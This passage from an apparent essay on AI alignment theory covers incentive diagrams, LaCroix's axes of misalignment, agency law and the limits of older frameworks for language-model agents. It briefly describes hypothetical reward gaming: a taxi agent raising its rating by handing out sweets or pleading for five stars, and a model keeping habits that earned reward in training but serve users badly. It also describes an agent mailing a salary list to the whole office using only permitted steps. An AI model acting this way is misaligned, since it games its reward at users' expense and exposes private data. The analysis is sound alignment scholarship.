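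Researchers who use these diagrams to study incentives usually follow the arrows to the agent's reward instead of the user's utility. An agent has a reason to control a variable if a path from its decision to its reward passes through that variable. Suppose the taxi's reward is the passenger's rating. The taxi can raise its rating by giving a better ride, but also by handing out sweets or pleading for five stars. A designer needs to look both for harm that doesn't affect the reward, which Shapiro and Shachter's condition detects, and for ways to gain reward that don't help the user, which the incentive diagram shows.

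Both approaches go back to the diagrams of Howard and Matheson, so their resemblance doesn't require any direct borrowing.

### Principals, preferences and the law

LaCroix shows where his account comes from by citing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and incomplete contracting as work that applies the economists' framework. He sorts misalignment along three axes: objectives, information and principals. A system can have a perfect objective and still fail its principal if nobody can check what it does. His example of how the axes interact is predictive policing, where developers train a system on biased arrest records and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it.

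Shapiro and Shachter's condition belongs mainly on the first axis. They also considered information, but their concern was what the agent can't perceive about its user, while LaCroix's is mostly what people can't find out about the system. Their proof covers only a single user, so it doesn't address his third axis.

Lawyers face a similar problem when an AI agent buys something its user didn't want. Under the common law of agency, a human agent generally has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. The test depends on a sensible reading of the instructions, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's implied terms do. But it also requires an agent whose beliefs a court can examine and who can be held liable for exceeding that authority. A program can't pay damages, so its user, its developer or the seller has to bear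 the loss.

Other critics reject the goal of satisfying anyone's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. For a taxi, these might include not frightening cyclists, whatever the passenger wants. A decision analyst could reply that many different rides would meet such standards, and that choosing among them requires something like a utility function. Icarus also separated what is legal from what is preferred, but its programmer defined what was legal without negotiating with anyone.

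Researchers still disagree about what an agent should be aligned with. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a set of Stanford teaching slides, treats what users intend, what they prefer and what would be good for them as rival targets, and adds morality as a fourth because the first three leave out everyone except the user. McKinlay and colleagues found that the papers in their review used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they call for alternatives to utility functions. They also think Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go too far in tracing the whole alignment problem to misspecified goals. They define alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, which suits changing preferences better than a single assessment before deployment, but their definition doesn't give designers a property they could prove a system has.

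### Agents whose actions nobody can list

Several of the early researchers' assumptions fail for agents built on language models. The most important is that somebody can write down what the agent may do. The simulated car's programmer could list its options by hand, but no such list exists for a language-model agent that can write and run code. A single line of 20 characters, typed with the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, has about 4 × 10³⁹ possible forms. Most are meaningless, but nobody can go through the rest and mark the harmful ones. McKinlay and colleagues quote an earlier paper's observation that a broader range of actions makes it harder to ensure alignment and increases the damage when alignment fails.

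The separation hypothesis then needs another way to describe what is legal. A designer can restrict permissions, for instance by letting the agent read certain files and send email only to colleagues. But an agent with both permissions can still send the salary list to the whole office. This is the same problem as the repeated lane changes, with far more ways to combine permitted steps. Weld and Etzioni's test doesn't help much either, because it requires a description of every effect of every action, and a program the agent has just written has no such description.

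Shapiro and Shachter also assumed an agent that tries to maximise a reward function its designer has written. Language model developers instead use rewards to adjust the model during training. In use, the model normally produces its output without calculating that reward, and it may have learned habits that earned reward in training but serve the user badly elsewhere. A proof that the reward was correct is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave.

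Language models make part of the old problem easier. The simulated car's designer had to translate a passenger's queasiness into penalties on changes of speed, whereas a language model can connect the passenger's own words with gentle braking. The model still can't tell whether this passenger feels sick unless she says so or a sensor shows it. It can also supply many of the unwritten terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind, such as leaving the vase intact, without anyone having to list them, but this means there is no list to check before the agent starts work.
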